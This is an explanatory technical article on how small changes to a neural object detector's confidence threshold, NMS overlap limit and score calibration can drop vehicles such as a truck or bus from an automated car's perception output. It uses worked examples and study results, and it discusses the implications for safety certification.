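# Sensitivity of neural object detectors to small parameter changes, and what it means for vehicle safety certification

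## What does an object detector output, and which settings decide what is kept?

An object detector finds objects in an image or a laser scan and names the kind of each one. An automated vehicle uses one to locate nearby cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and planning software uses the resulting list to choose a path and a speed. Most modern detectors are neural networks trained on many labelled examples. Such a network produces far more candidate boxes than there are objects, so engineers place a chain of filters behind it, each with a setting that a person chooses. The best known setting is the confidence threshold (t), the score below which the software discards a box. Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022) found in *Safe Perception* that a change of 0.1 in t made a detector miss an entire truck directly in front of the car.

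Certifying a vehicle requires evidence that it is safe enough for public roads, and an authority or independent assessor must accept that evidence. For a detector, the evidence describes one operating point, meaning one full set of decision settings and the errors that result. If a small change in a setting can remove a truck from the detector's output, the evidence may not apply to a vehicle whose settings differ from those the assessor saw.

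### From one scan to a list of objects

*Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) describes a detector's output as a list of bounding boxes with labels and confidence scores. A bounding box is a rectangle in a camera image, or a cuboid in a three-dimensional scan, that fits tightly around an object. The label names the object's class, such as car or pedestrian. The confidence score is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher number means the network responded more strongly to that class. A score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean there is a 70 per cent chance that the object exists.

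The truck mentioned above disappeared from the output of PointPillars (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018), a detector designed for lidar. A lidar sensor measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. The software first divides the ground into squares 16 centimetres on a side and groups the points above each square into a vertical column, or pillar. Only about 3 per cent of the pillars contain any points. A small network converts the contents of each pillar into 64 numbers, which the software places at the pillar's position on the grid. The result resembles an image of the scene from above. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, then extracts patterns at several scales.

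The last part of the network, the detection head, starts with anchors, which are template boxes that the designers place across the grid in advance. The template for a car is 1.6 metres wide, 3.9 metres long and 1.5 metres high, and is placed in two orientations. For each anchor, the head computes a class score and corrections to the template's position, size and heading.

Nearly all the candidate boxes an object detector produces are background or repeat an object that another box already covers. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) reports about 100,000 candidate locations per image for detectors that score every position in a single pass. YOLO26, a current detector family from the company Ultralytics, produces 8,400 candidates for an image of 640 by 640 pixels. Other designs start with fewer, such as the 500 proposals of a lidar detector in Autoware,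 an open-source software stack for automated driving. By comparison, an average annotated frame in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, has about 20 cars.

The score filter removes most of the background. It compares each candidate's score with t and discards the candidate if the score is lower.

Duplicates are the job of non-maximum suppression (NMS), which needs a measure of how far two boxes overlap. That measure is intersection over union (IoU):

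IoU = area that both boxes share / total area that the two boxes cover together

For cuboids, intersection over union (IoU) is calculated from volume instead of area. If two boxes around the same car are each 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and one is shifted a metre forward, they share 6 square metres and together cover 10, so their IoU is 0.6. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) starts with the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, then repeats this with the next remaining box. A limit of 0.5 removes the lower-scoring car box, while a limit of 0.7 keeps both. The detector in *Faster R-CNN* (2015) starts from about 20,000 anchors on a typical image, and NMS at 0.7 leaves roughly 2,000 regions for a second network to process. NMS can also delete the box of a real object, such as a pedestrian standing partly behind another in a camera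 image, because it treats any box that overlaps enough with a higher-scoring one as a duplicate.

A cap on the number of boxes usually comes last. For example, *RetinaMask* (2019) drops boxes that score under 0.05, keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring boxes from each of the network's prediction layers, applies NMS with an overlap limit of 0.4 within each class, and then keeps the 100 highest-scoring boxes in the image. Some detectors don't need NMS. YOLO26 has an alternative output head trained to produce one box per object, with slightly lower benchmark accuracy, but Ultralytics still filters that head's boxes by confidence and limits their number.

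In a vehicle, the surviving boxes usually go to a tracker, which links them across successive scans. Many trackers report an object only after it has been detected in a set number of scans, called the confirmation count, so that a box that appears in only one scan does not reach the planner. With ten scans a second and a confirmation count of three, the tracker reports an object 0.2 seconds after the first detection, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres in that time. The delay can be longer for an object whose score fluctuates around t, because its box may be discarded in some scans.

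### Who chooses the settings, and when

These settings are separate from the network's own parameters, which are its weights. The weights are the very large collection of numbers the network uses to turn a scan into scores and boxes, and they are set by training. Lang and colleagues started from random weights and used an optimisation algorithm to adjust them over 160 passes through the training data, reducing the difference between the network's boxes and the annotated ones. The decision settings apply to the trained network's output. Changing one requires no training data and often takes only an edit to a text file.

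A detector's developers choose default values, and whoever builds the detector into a vehicle can override them. Ultralytics accepts t, the NMS limit and the cap as arguments each time the network runs. Autoware's programs read their values from a parameter file at start-up, and according to Autoware's *Parameters*, those values may need to be changed depending on the application. Some settings are harder to change. For example, if a developer exports YOLO26 with NMS built in, the cap generally becomes part of the exported file, and changing it requires a new export.

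The table gives some values from published documentation, including TIER IV's *CenterPoint TensorRT*, which covers an older version of a lidar detector for vehicles.

| Setting | Effect of a higher value | Values in use |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold (t) | Fewer boxes survive | 0.25 (Ultralytics); 0.4 (TIER IV) |
| NMS overlap limit (IoU) | More overlapping boxes survive | 0.5 (Ultralytics); 0.1 (Autoware, for one of its detectors) |
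| Cap on boxes | The list can grow longer | 300 (Ultralytics); 100 (*RetinaMask*) |
| Tracker's confirmation count | Objects appear later, with fewer brief false ones | 3 in the example above |

Autoware also has smaller settings that let an integrator restrict NMS to certain classes and to pairs of boxes within a set distance of each other.

Defaults can also change without any decision by the vehicle's engineers. The current Ultralytics limit for NMS is 0.5, but an older copy of the same settings table on DagsHub, a site that hosts code and data, lists 0.7. A team that relied on the default and then updated the library could get different boxes from the same weights and image. For example, a limit of 0.7 keeps both of the car boxes with an IoU of 0.6, while a limit of 0.5 removes the lower-scoring one.

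### Counting misses and false alarms

To count errors, an evaluator compares the boxes that were kept with the ground truth, the boxes that annotators drew around the real objects. A box commonly counts as a match if its IoU with a ground-truth box is at least 0.5. Rønnestad and colleagues used the distance between the centres of the boxes instead, and Buerkle and colleagues accepted any overlap because they mainly wanted to know whether the detector had found the object. A stricter rule turns some detections into errors even though the detector's output is the same, so error counts from different studies are not directly comparable.

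A detection that matches a real object is a true positive (TP). A false alarm, or false positive (FP), is a detection that matches no real object. A miss, or false negative (FN), is a real object with no matching detection. Two ratios follow from these counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. There is no useful count of true negatives, because any image contains unlimited possible boxes with no object in them.

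Suppose a scene contains a car, a cyclist and a truck, and the network's five best candidates are the ones below. No two of them overlap, so NMS removes none of them.

| Candidate's label | Score | What is really there | t = 0.3 | t = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.92 | Car | Keep | Keep |
| Cyclist | 0.55 | Cyclist | Keep | Keep |
| Truck | 0.36 | Truck | Keep | Discard |
| Pedestrian | 0.34 | Bush | Keep | Discard |
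| Car | 0.31 | Reflection | Keep | Discard |

At t = 0.3 there are no misses and two false alarms, so recall is 1 and precision is 3/5. Raising t to 0.4 leaves the network's scores unchanged but removes both false alarms, so precision rises to 1. However, the detector now misses the truck, and recall falls to 2/3.

Average precision (AP), the standard benchmark score, summarises precision and recall over all thresholds instead of at one. An evaluator lowers t step by step, notes the precision at each level of recall, and takes a weighted mean. In the example, the boxes on the three real objects all score higher than the two false boxes. If the five boxes count as one class, precision stays at 1 until the detector has found all three objects, so AP is 1.0. A detector with a perfect AP can therefore still miss the truck at t = 0.4. Benchmark studies can avoid choosing t. *Object Detection as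 Probabilistic Set Prediction* (2022), for example, uses no confidence threshold in its experiments and allows each detector 100 boxes per image. A vehicle cannot act on 100 boxes per image, most of them wrong, so its engineers have to choose a value for t.

### What the two errors cost a vehicle

A missed object can cause a collision because the planner cannot brake for an object missing from its list. Buerkle and colleagues point out that such an error can spread through the rest of the software and cause dangerous driving, even when the decision-making part has its own safety measures.

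A false alarm can make the vehicle brake unnecessarily, which may surprise the driver behind. Autoware's *Tuning perception* describes a case on a university campus where speed bumps and steep roads left "ghost points" in the lidar data, and the vehicle stopped although the road was clear. The filter that separates ground from obstacles caused the problem. This filter is not a neural network, but the fix involved the same trade-off between false alarms and missed obstacles. The guide raises the filter's slope limit from 10 to 30 degrees and warns that a higher limit may lead to more false negatives.

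Raising t does not reliably remove false alarms either. *MirrorGuard* (2026) reports tests in which a mirror produced a phantom object in a lidar scan. Autoware's detector gave the phantom a score as high as 0.705, while the median score of the real objects it detected was 0.70. A threshold high enough to reject the phantom would also have rejected about half of those real objects.

How high t should be depends on what each error costs. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) gives the rule in mathematical form. Let p be the probability that a box with a certain score is a real object, C_FN the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Discarding the box has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. It pays to keep the box when

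p / (1 − p) ≥ C_FP / C_FN

and the best t is the lowest score at which this holds. If both errors cost the same, the software should keep boxes that are at least 50 per cent likely to be real. If a miss costs nine times as much, it should keep them from 10 per cent upwards. The rule needs p, however, and the network supplies only a score, so developers have to estimate the link between the two from test data. That link may itself vary with the distance of the object.

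Many developers use a simpler method. They try a series of values of t on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training) and choose the one with the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025) set the threshold for its YOLO detectors this way. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so a miss carries the same weight as a false alarm, and missing a truck ahead carries the same weight as missing a parked car far away. For the five boxes above, F1 is 0.75 at t = 0.3 and 0.80 at t = 0.4, so this method would choose 0.4 and miss the truck.

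The chosen threshold then tends to stay fixed whatever the conditions. According to *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026), most AI systems use the same threshold for good and bad images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies that tuned a separate threshold for each class. Both did so only once, on data like the training data, and neither method guarantees a particular miss rate when conditions differ from those in that data.

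## Do large, close objects vanish when the threshold moves slightly?

Large, close objects occasionally vanish when the threshold t moves slightly, though most score high enough to remain detected. Buerkle and colleagues at Intel Labs ran the same detector at several thresholds and counted its errors at each one. In that test, a small change in t caused the detector to miss the truck directly ahead of the car.

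### The Intel Labs sweep

The researchers trained PointPillars on a public driving dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. They then varied t without changing the trained network, which is known as a threshold sweep. They counted only objects on the road within 36 metres ahead of the vehicle and 8.5 metres to the side. They argue that, under reasonable worst-case assumptions about how other road users move, anything that could threaten the vehicle lies inside this zone. The validation frames contained 3,046 such objects. The F1 values in the last column are calculated from the published counts.

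| t | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 | 99.4% | 93.1% | 0.962 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 115 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 0.978 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 | 98.9% | 98.5% | 0.987 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 | 97.0% | 99.7% | 0.984 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 | 82.2% | 100% | 0.902 |

Raising t from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers recall only from 98.9 to 97.0 per cent, but the number of missed objects rises by 56, from 34 to 90. The detector also produces 36 fewer false alarms, which offsets most of the increase in misses, so F1 hardly changes.

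If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the weighted total is 9 × 34 + 45 = 351 at t = 0.3 and 9 × 90 + 9 = 819 at t = 0.5, more than twice as high. The lowest total in the table is 295, at t = 0.2. Lowering the threshold further to 0.1 recovers only two more objects and adds 109 false alarms.

### The truck and the cyclist

Buerkle and colleagues show the truck scene at thresholds of t = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They do not say in the text whether the truck disappeared at 0.4 or at 0.5, but its score was presumably between 0.3 and 0.5.

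Recall cannot reflect how serious it is for the planner to lose the whole truck. The truck is one of 3,046 objects, so missing it lowers recall by about 0.03 percentage points, the same as missing a half-hidden car at the edge of the zone.

At t = 0.3 and below, most of the missed objects were partly hidden behind something else, and the researchers do not expect those misses to cause a safety problem. At higher thresholds, prominent objects went missing too, but the researchers do not report how many.

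One object the detector missed at t = 0.3 was a cyclist in plain view. The researchers show this scene only at that threshold, so it is unclear whether the detector would have found the cyclist at a lower one. They use the cyclist and the truck to argue for a separate monitor that checks the detector's output.

Other work has found the same gap between a good average and a bad single case. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a safety score for perception systems. In its tests, the detector found most objects, and recall dropped to 0.667 in only a few scenarios. The safety score for object detection averaged about 0.7, where 1 is safe, but fell as low as 0.02 because the detector sometimes missed a highly critical object.

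*SToRe3D* (2026) counts another road user as relevant if their path comes within 1.2 metres of the vehicle's own path over the next five seconds. About 10 per cent of the road users in nuScenes qualify, or roughly three per frame. A detector could therefore miss every relevant road user and still reach 90 per cent recall. The smaller of two networks in the study missed a car stopped ahead near an intersection and a nearby pedestrian about to cross, while the larger one found both. Because this comparison changed the network and not t, it is evidence about averages rather than about the effect of moving the threshold.

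The Intel Labs result only weakly supports a general rule because it covers one detector and one dataset, with a few pictured scenes. The table has no row for t = 0.4, so it does not show how many of the 56 objects disappeared in each step of 0.1. The total of 3,046 counts annotated boxes, so a vehicle that stays in the zone for several frames may be counted more than once.

The researchers' data split probably makes the detector look better than it is. They set aside about 5 per cent of the frames of each scene for validation and trained on the rest, so the training data included the same streets, and probably many of the same vehicles, from moments earlier or later. The detector might miss more objects on unfamiliar roads. The lenient matching rule, which accepted any overlap, also improved the results.

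### A bus below the best threshold

A large vehicle can also fall below a carefully tuned threshold. In *Object criticality for safer navigation*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) tuned two existing detectors on ten 20-second sequences from nuScenes and judged each threshold by its effect on planning.

For every value of t, they gave the surviving boxes to a planning model, which predicts where the vehicle will be over the next four seconds. They then computed the planning KL-divergence (PKL), which measures how much this prediction differs from the one the model makes from the annotated objects. A PKL of 0 means the detector's errors had no effect on the plan, and higher values are worse.

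The best threshold for the detector REG was 0.55 by both mean and median PKL. For the other detector, FCOS3D, it was 0.15 by the mean and 0.25 by the median, so a threshold that suits one detector can be far from the best for another.

At t = 0.55, a well-chosen threshold, REG missed a bus. The network had produced a box for it, but with a score below 0.55. Ceccarelli and Montecchi do not report the exact score, so lowering t slightly might not have been enough to keep the box.

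The researchers then tried a rule that takes danger into account. Their software gives each box a criticality between 0 and 1, based on the object's distance from the vehicle, whether the two are on course to collide, and how soon they would collide. The rule keeps every box whose criticality is above a set limit, whatever its confidence score. Other boxes still have to pass the confidence threshold.

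With a criticality limit of 0.8, the rule recovered the bus. The box was too small and its orientation was slightly wrong, but it still brought the planned path closer to the one based on the annotations.

Across all ten sequences, however, planning got slightly worse. The rule's best results came from a limit of 0.95, which protects only boxes very close to the vehicle. Even then, the mean PKL was 81.4, against 79.0 with the confidence threshold alone, and the median was 27.3, against 22.7. Planning suffers because the software calculates criticality from the candidate box itself, so a phantom box just ahead of the car also has a high criticality, and the planner changes its path to avoid an object that does not exist.

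The opposite filter worked much better on this measure. When Ceccarelli and Montecchi kept t at 0.55 and also removed boxes of low criticality, REG's mean PKL fell from 79.0 to 43.8.

These results don't show whether the rule that kept the bus detection makes driving safer. PKL measures how far a plan departs from the one based on the annotations, so an unnecessary detour can raise it just as a dangerous path can. The researchers acknowledge that PKL does not indicate whether a path is safe. They suggest a compromise in which t depends on an object's criticality, but they had not yet tested it. Their data cover little more than three minutes of driving.

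### Misses that a lower threshold cannot recover

Both the criticality rule and a lower t work only if the network produces a usable box. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* examines when this happens in two camera detectors, EfficientDet (from Google) and YOLOv11 (an earlier relative of YOLO26). The study treats a miss as unrecoverable if the network produces no box for the object or gives the box a score below 0.1.

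The floor of 0.1 is practical: a lower threshold would keep some of these boxes, but very few boxes with such low scores belong to real objects. Even just above the floor, most of the boxes added by lowering the threshold match no annotated object. On held-out images from KITTI, a driving dataset recorded in Germany, lowering t from 0.5 to 0.4 gave EfficientDet 965 more correct detections and 485 more unmatched boxes. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 gave 1,415 more correct detections and 23,333 more unmatched boxes. Some of the unmatched boxes may surround real objects that the annotators overlooked.

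Unrecoverable misses are most common among distant objects. The study's depth scale runs from 0 at the nearest point in the image to 1 at the farthest. EfficientDet had a higher rate of these misses beyond 0.7 in all four image collections tested. Many distant objects that the networks did find scored only 0.3 to 0.6. In one KITTI example, pedestrians beyond a depth of 0.8 scored between 0.53 and 0.66, so a threshold of 0.70 removed them.

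If lidar detectors behave the same way, a truck directly ahead should be one of the last objects to disappear as t rises. The Intel Labs truck would then be an exception, and an engineer who looked only at how scores decline with distance would not expect it.

The number of unmatched boxes added by recovering the remaining misses also depends on depth. In drone images and general photographs, lowering t recovered objects at middle distances without a proportional rise in unmatched boxes, but beyond a depth of 0.8 it risked adding many. On KITTI, the starting value of t also mattered. There was more room to recover distant objects from t = 0.9 than from t = 0.4, where the next boxes to be admitted were already doubtful.

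The study therefore let t vary with depth and fitted the curve on validation images. In total, across both detectors, all four collections and nine starting thresholds, this added 22,042 correct detections on held-out images and only 2,412 unmatched boxes. This trade is favourable, but the gain is about 1 per cent of all correct detections. With EfficientDet on KITTI at a starting threshold of 0.7, the method made results worse, losing 257 correct detections and adding 116 unmatched boxes.

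*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* measured how many objects a detector misses whatever the threshold. It used YOLOv8x, another Ultralytics model, and kept every box with a score of at least 0.001. Between 11 and 18 per cent of the annotated objects still had no matching box.

Such misses limit any plan to set t low enough that no important object is lost. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes one such plan, which treats every foreground pedestrian as safety-critical and looks for the threshold with the lowest miss rate for this group on validation data. That threshold becomes the upper limit for t, because lowering t further cannot cause more foreground misses.

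If the miss rate at the limit is zero, the detector finds every foreground pedestrian in those images, but it could still miss pedestrians in others. The study does not establish how far detectors can meet the requirement. In the Intel Labs sweep, PointPillars still missed 18 objects at t = 0.1, although most of the objects it missed at low thresholds were partly hidden.

### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

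Recent sweeps show the same overall pattern: misses accumulate as t rises, while some benchmark scores barely move. The size of the effect varies widely. None of the results below follows a single truck or bus from one threshold to the next, so they do not replicate the Intel Labs case. Several also use older networks, such as EfficientDet from 2020 and YOLOv8 from 2023, so they are weak evidence about the newest designs.

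The counts in *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* allow a rough comparison with the Intel Labs figures for the same change in t.

| Detector and images | Correct detections at t = 0.3 | Correct detections at t = 0.5 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, Lyft | 3,012 | 2,956 | 1.9% |
| EfficientDet, KITTI, held-out | 22,946 | 20,838 | 9.2% |
| EfficientDet, KITTI, validation | 5,039 | 3,783 | 24.9% |
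| YOLOv11, VisDrone, held-out | 135,932 | 105,195 | 22.6% |
| YOLOv11, VisDrone, validation | 16,727 | 12,407 | 25.8% |

The camera detectors lost a much larger share, but their tests were harder. They included distant objects and required an IoU of 0.5, and the researchers had deliberately trained these networks on only a tenth of the usual data. VisDrone consists of images taken from drones, in which most objects are small. The two KITTI rows are perhaps the most useful for anyone planning a test, because the share lost by the same detector on the same dataset was 9 per cent on one set of images and 25 per cent on the other.

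Losses of this kind can leave AP almost unchanged. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) raised the threshold of a 3D detector from 0.05 to 0.50, which discarded six of every seven detections. Mean AP, the average of AP over the object classes, fell by only 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. AP depends on how the boxes are ranked by confidence, and the many low-confidence boxes at the end of the ranking have little effect on it.

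Most of the discarded boxes were probably no loss, because even at t = 0.40 the detector produced 63,622 boxes for cars, while the data contained only 53,043 annotated cars. Mean AP does not show whether any of the few good boxes discarded marked a vehicle directly ahead.

Some detectors are much less sensitive to the threshold. *Automated Dislocation Detection in Electron Channelling Contrast Imaging* (2026) used YOLOv8 to find crystal defects in microscope images. F1 stayed nearly level from about t = 0.05 to t = 0.7 and collapsed only above that. According to the study, data with more confusing false positives would behave differently, and road scenes are likely to have more of them because of bushes and reflections. A level F1 curve also gives limited reassurance for a vehicle, because F1 in the Intel Labs sweep changed by less than 0.004 between t = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the range in which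 the truck disappeared.

Objects can also drop below t when the settings stay the same, because scores change with the conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* tested this on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. A threshold chosen to miss at most 20 per cent of objects on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Lowering t until the night-time miss rate was back within 20 per cent produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

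## Why can a small change remove a prominent object?

The detector discards any object that scores below the confidence threshold. At t = 0.4, a truck with a score of 0.399 is removed from the list, while one with a score of 0.401 stays. The planner receives no information that the missing truck almost passed.

### What a threshold step removes

Let s be the best score among the boxes that match a real object. The object's score margin is

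m = s − t

The detector finds an object if its margin m, the object's score minus the detection threshold t, is zero or more, and misses it if m is negative. If an engineer raises t by an amount d, the detector loses every object with a score of at least t but below t + d, and its results for other objects stay the same.

Across a whole dataset, the effect looks gradual. The number of objects lost is roughly N × f(t) × d, where N is the number of objects, f(t) is the density of their scores near the threshold t, and d is the size of the step, so halving d roughly halves the loss. But a single truck is lost entirely if its score lies within the step, whether the step is 0.01 or 0.1.

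*Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (Gilg, Teepe and colleagues, 2023) notes that detection scores usually cluster near 0 and 1. So few objects have scores in the middle, which helps explain why the totals in a sweep can change so little in that range.

At t = 0.4, a truck that scores 0.42 in one scan also disappears if its score drops by 0.03 in the next.

### From the network's raw output to a score

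How far a score moves depends on the last step of its calculation. The network first computes a raw output z, which can be any positive or negative number. Many detectors then convert z into a score with the sigmoid function:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An output z of 0 gives a score s of 0.5, and large positive outputs give scores close to 1. The slope of this sigmoid curve is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. The same change in z therefore moves a score near 0.5 much further than a score near 1. Raising a score from 0.3 to 0.4 takes an increase in z of about 0.44, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 takes about 0.81.

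The table shows how far z can fall before the detector loses an object at t = 0.4.

| Score | Raw output z | Slope | Fall in z that reaches t = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.16 | 1.79 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.05 | 3.35 |

A disturbance that lowers z, the detector's score before the sigmoid, by 0.25 reduces the confidence for an object at 0.45 to 0.39, so the detector misses it. The same disturbance reduces the confidence for an object at 0.95 only to 0.94.

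A small change in the network's output most easily flips mid-range scores. A change in t, by contrast, removes the most objects where scores are most crowded, often near the top of the scale. In the Intel Labs sweep, losses were much heavier above t = 0.5 than below it.

### How a large, close object gets a middling score

Larger objects normally get higher confidence scores. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) found that when a detector searches for whatever object a user names in text, its scores depend partly on the object's size and partly on how well the object fits the name. Correcting for size raised the share of small objects found among the ten highest-scoring boxes from 0.347 to 0.415. The share for large objects fell by 6 per cent, but that drop was not statistically significant. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*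 (2021) also found a link between box size and confidence. If a nearby truck scores only 0.4, some other factor probably outweighs its size.

One possibility is that the edge of the image cuts off part of the truck. In *From Black-box to White-box*, Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues (2021) tested two camera detectors on people in COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and found that scores matched the actual share of correct boxes less well near the image borders. This does not necessarily mean that the scores were lower there. The researchers suggest that cropped objects are harder to detect, but they did not test this.

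The truck may also be of a type that is rare in the training data. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) reports the average gap between a box's score and its IoU with the real object. Even after score correction, the gap was about 17 percentage points on LVIS, a dataset of roughly 1,000 classes, many of them rare. It was 7 to 9 points on COCO, though with different detectors. *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving* (Khandal and Vidyarthi, 2021) reports that seated people, an uncommon class, were among the three classes whose AP fell most under each kind of simulated image damage. Neither result shows that rarity alone lowers the score of a large object in a clear image.

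An unusual view of an object, such as a truck lying on its side, is a plausible cause for the same reason, but none of these studies measured its effect.

Another possible cause is a score split between classes. In some detection heads, including Faster R-CNN's, the probabilities of all the classes and the background must sum to 1. Faster R-CNN discards a box if its highest probability is below the threshold, as Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024) describe in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*. Suppose a box gets 0.38 for truck and 0.35 for bus, with the remaining 0.27 spread over the background and other classes. At t = 0.4, the box is discarded, even though the network gave a probability of 0.73 to the object being a truck or a bus.

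If the raw output for bus were 0.5 higher, the bus score would rise to 0.47 and the truck score would fall to 0.31. The vehicle would then stay on the list, possibly with the wrong label. Labelling a truck as a bus is far better than missing it, because the planner can still brake for it.

The splitting follows from the arithmetic, but these studies did not count how often it removes large vehicles. Huseljic and colleagues do show a real photograph in which the network gave slightly more probability to the background than to a giraffe, presumably because of a fence in the picture. If a head applies a separate sigmoid to each class, the scores need not sum to one, so truck and bus could both score 0.6. NMS within each class would then leave two boxes on one vehicle.

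All these measurements come from camera images, whereas the Intel Labs truck disappeared from a lidar detector's output. The measurements suggest possible explanations for the truck's score but don't show which one applies.

### Do the scores mean what they appear to mean?

A detector has good score calibration if its scores match how often its boxes are correct. For example, 70 per cent of boxes with a score of 0.7 should match a real object. Score calibration is unrelated to calibration data, the automotive term for parameter values that engineers set after the code is built.

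The usual measure is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced. Evaluators sort the boxes into bins by score and average the gaps:

D-ECE = Σ (n_j / n) × |average score in bin j − precision in bin j|

Here n_j is the number of boxes in bin j and n is the total number of boxes. If boxes with an average score of 0.70 are right 85 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.15 and the detector is underconfident in that range. It is overconfident if they are right only 55 per cent of the time. The bins can also separate boxes by position and size.

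Average precision (AP) does not reveal these gaps. *Beyond Classification* (2023) found that the detector FCOS was better calibrated than RetinaNet on medium-sized objects, even though both had the same AP on them.

With calibrated scores, engineers could use the cost rule directly, because the score would equal the probability p. However, a calibrated detector can still discard the truck's box. If it produces 100 boxes with a score of 0.35, about 35 of them match real objects, but a threshold of 0.4 discards those along with the rest.

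The D-ECE also does not count missed objects. A detector can therefore achieve a low calibration error by discarding nearly all its boxes, as Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*. They propose an error calculated for each real object, so that a missed object counts against the detector.

Developers can correct the scores of a trained detector without retraining it. One method, Platt scaling, multiplies the raw output by a, adds b, and then applies the sigmoid. Developers fit a and b on labelled images. As long as a is positive, the boxes stay in the same order by score. If an engineer also converts the threshold t in the same way, the detector keeps exactly the same boxes.

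For example, with a = 2 and b = 0, a score of 0.45 becomes 0.40 and a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.31. The object's margin grows from 0.05 to 0.09, but relative to the new scale, its raw output is no further from the threshold. If the engineer forgets to convert the threshold t, an object that used to score 0.44 disappears because its new score, 0.38, is below 0.40.

Such corrections can work well on average. Kuzucu and colleagues corrected 14 detectors with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve of no fixed shape. The gap between score and IoU was 10.6 to 34.4 points before correction and 6.7 to 8.9 afterwards, with almost no change in detection accuracy. The results depended heavily on the data used to fit the correction. One detector had a D-ECE of 12.8 per cent on COCO. A correction fitted on COCO images reduced that to 1.3 per cent, but one fitted on a different photo collection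 raised it to 14.2 per cent.

### How NMS changes the meaning of a score

Schwaiger and colleagues compared calibration before and after NMS, using boxes that scored at least 0.3. With an overlap limit of 0.5, NMS reduced Faster R-CNN's boxes from 37,355 to 4,496. When a box needed an IoU of 0.6 to count as correct, the scores matched precision fairly well before NMS, with a D-ECE of 4.6 per cent. After NMS, the D-ECE was 9.4 per cent and the detector was clearly overconfident.

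Non-maximum suppression (NMS) can make a detector's scores overconfident even though it leaves the surviving scores unchanged. Suppose ten boxes each score 0.8, and eight of them surround the same car while the other two surround separate patches of background. Eight of the ten are correct, so the scores match the detector's accuracy. NMS then deletes seven of the eight car boxes. Only one of the three remaining boxes is correct, but all three still score 0.8.

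Calibrating the scores before NMS did not solve the problem, because the detectors were overconfident again after NMS. An engineer who changes the NMS limit should also check the score threshold t, since a detection scored 0.4 may now have a different chance of being correct.

Huseljic and colleagues also found that Faster R-CNN became overconfident after filtering, but in their tests the unfiltered scores for objects were underconfident. The two studies evaluated different sets of boxes. Schwaiger and colleagues looked only at people and left out boxes with low scores, while Huseljic and colleagues included every box and several classes.

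### The same threshold in different detectors

The loss function, which training minimises, also affects the detector's scores. For a real object with score s, the standard cross-entropy loss is −ln(s). The focal loss of Lin and colleagues multiplies this by (1 − s)^γ, usually with γ = 2. At a score of 0.9 the multiplier is 0.01, so training does little to push the score closer to 1.

Schwaiger and colleagues found that RetinaNet, which Lin and colleagues trained with focal loss, was underconfident before NMS. Boxes with a score of 0.6, for example, were correct more than 60% of the time. After NMS, scores below 0.5 were overconfident and scores above 0.5 were underconfident.

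Comparisons between detectors also depend on t. Of the five detectors Kuzucu and colleagues plotted, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at t = 0.3 and the best at t = 0.7.

Good thresholds can also be much lower than the common defaults. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tested thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 on four open-vocabulary detectors and chose the one with the best benchmark score for each. The chosen threshold was 0.2 for two detectors and 0.15 for the other two, so t = 0.4 is at least twice the chosen value for all four.

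A team that replaces one detector with another and keeps the old value of t has therefore changed the operating point, even though the setting is the same. A similar problem arises when developers combine detectors. *MoCaE* reports that simply merging their outputs can make detection worse, because the detector with the highest scores dominates whether or not it is the most accurate.

### When two real vehicles overlap

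The NMS limit is a second hard cutoff, and it can remove an object even when its score is high. Suppose a camera image shows two cars, one partly behind the other. Their boxes are the same height and 100 pixels wide, and the second box is 32 pixels to the right of the first. They share 68 pixels of width and together cover 132, so their IoU is about 0.52.

The front car scores 0.90 and the second car 0.80. With an IoU limit of 0.50, NMS treats the second box as a duplicate and deletes it, but with a limit of 0.55 it keeps both. Lowering the score threshold t cannot bring the second car back, because its score is already above t. If its box were two pixels further to the right, the IoU would be 0.49 and NMS would keep both boxes even at the 0.50 limit.

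A third car makes the effect of the limit harder to predict. Its box is 25 pixels to the right of the second car's box, so its IoU is 0.60 with that box but 0.27 with the front car's.

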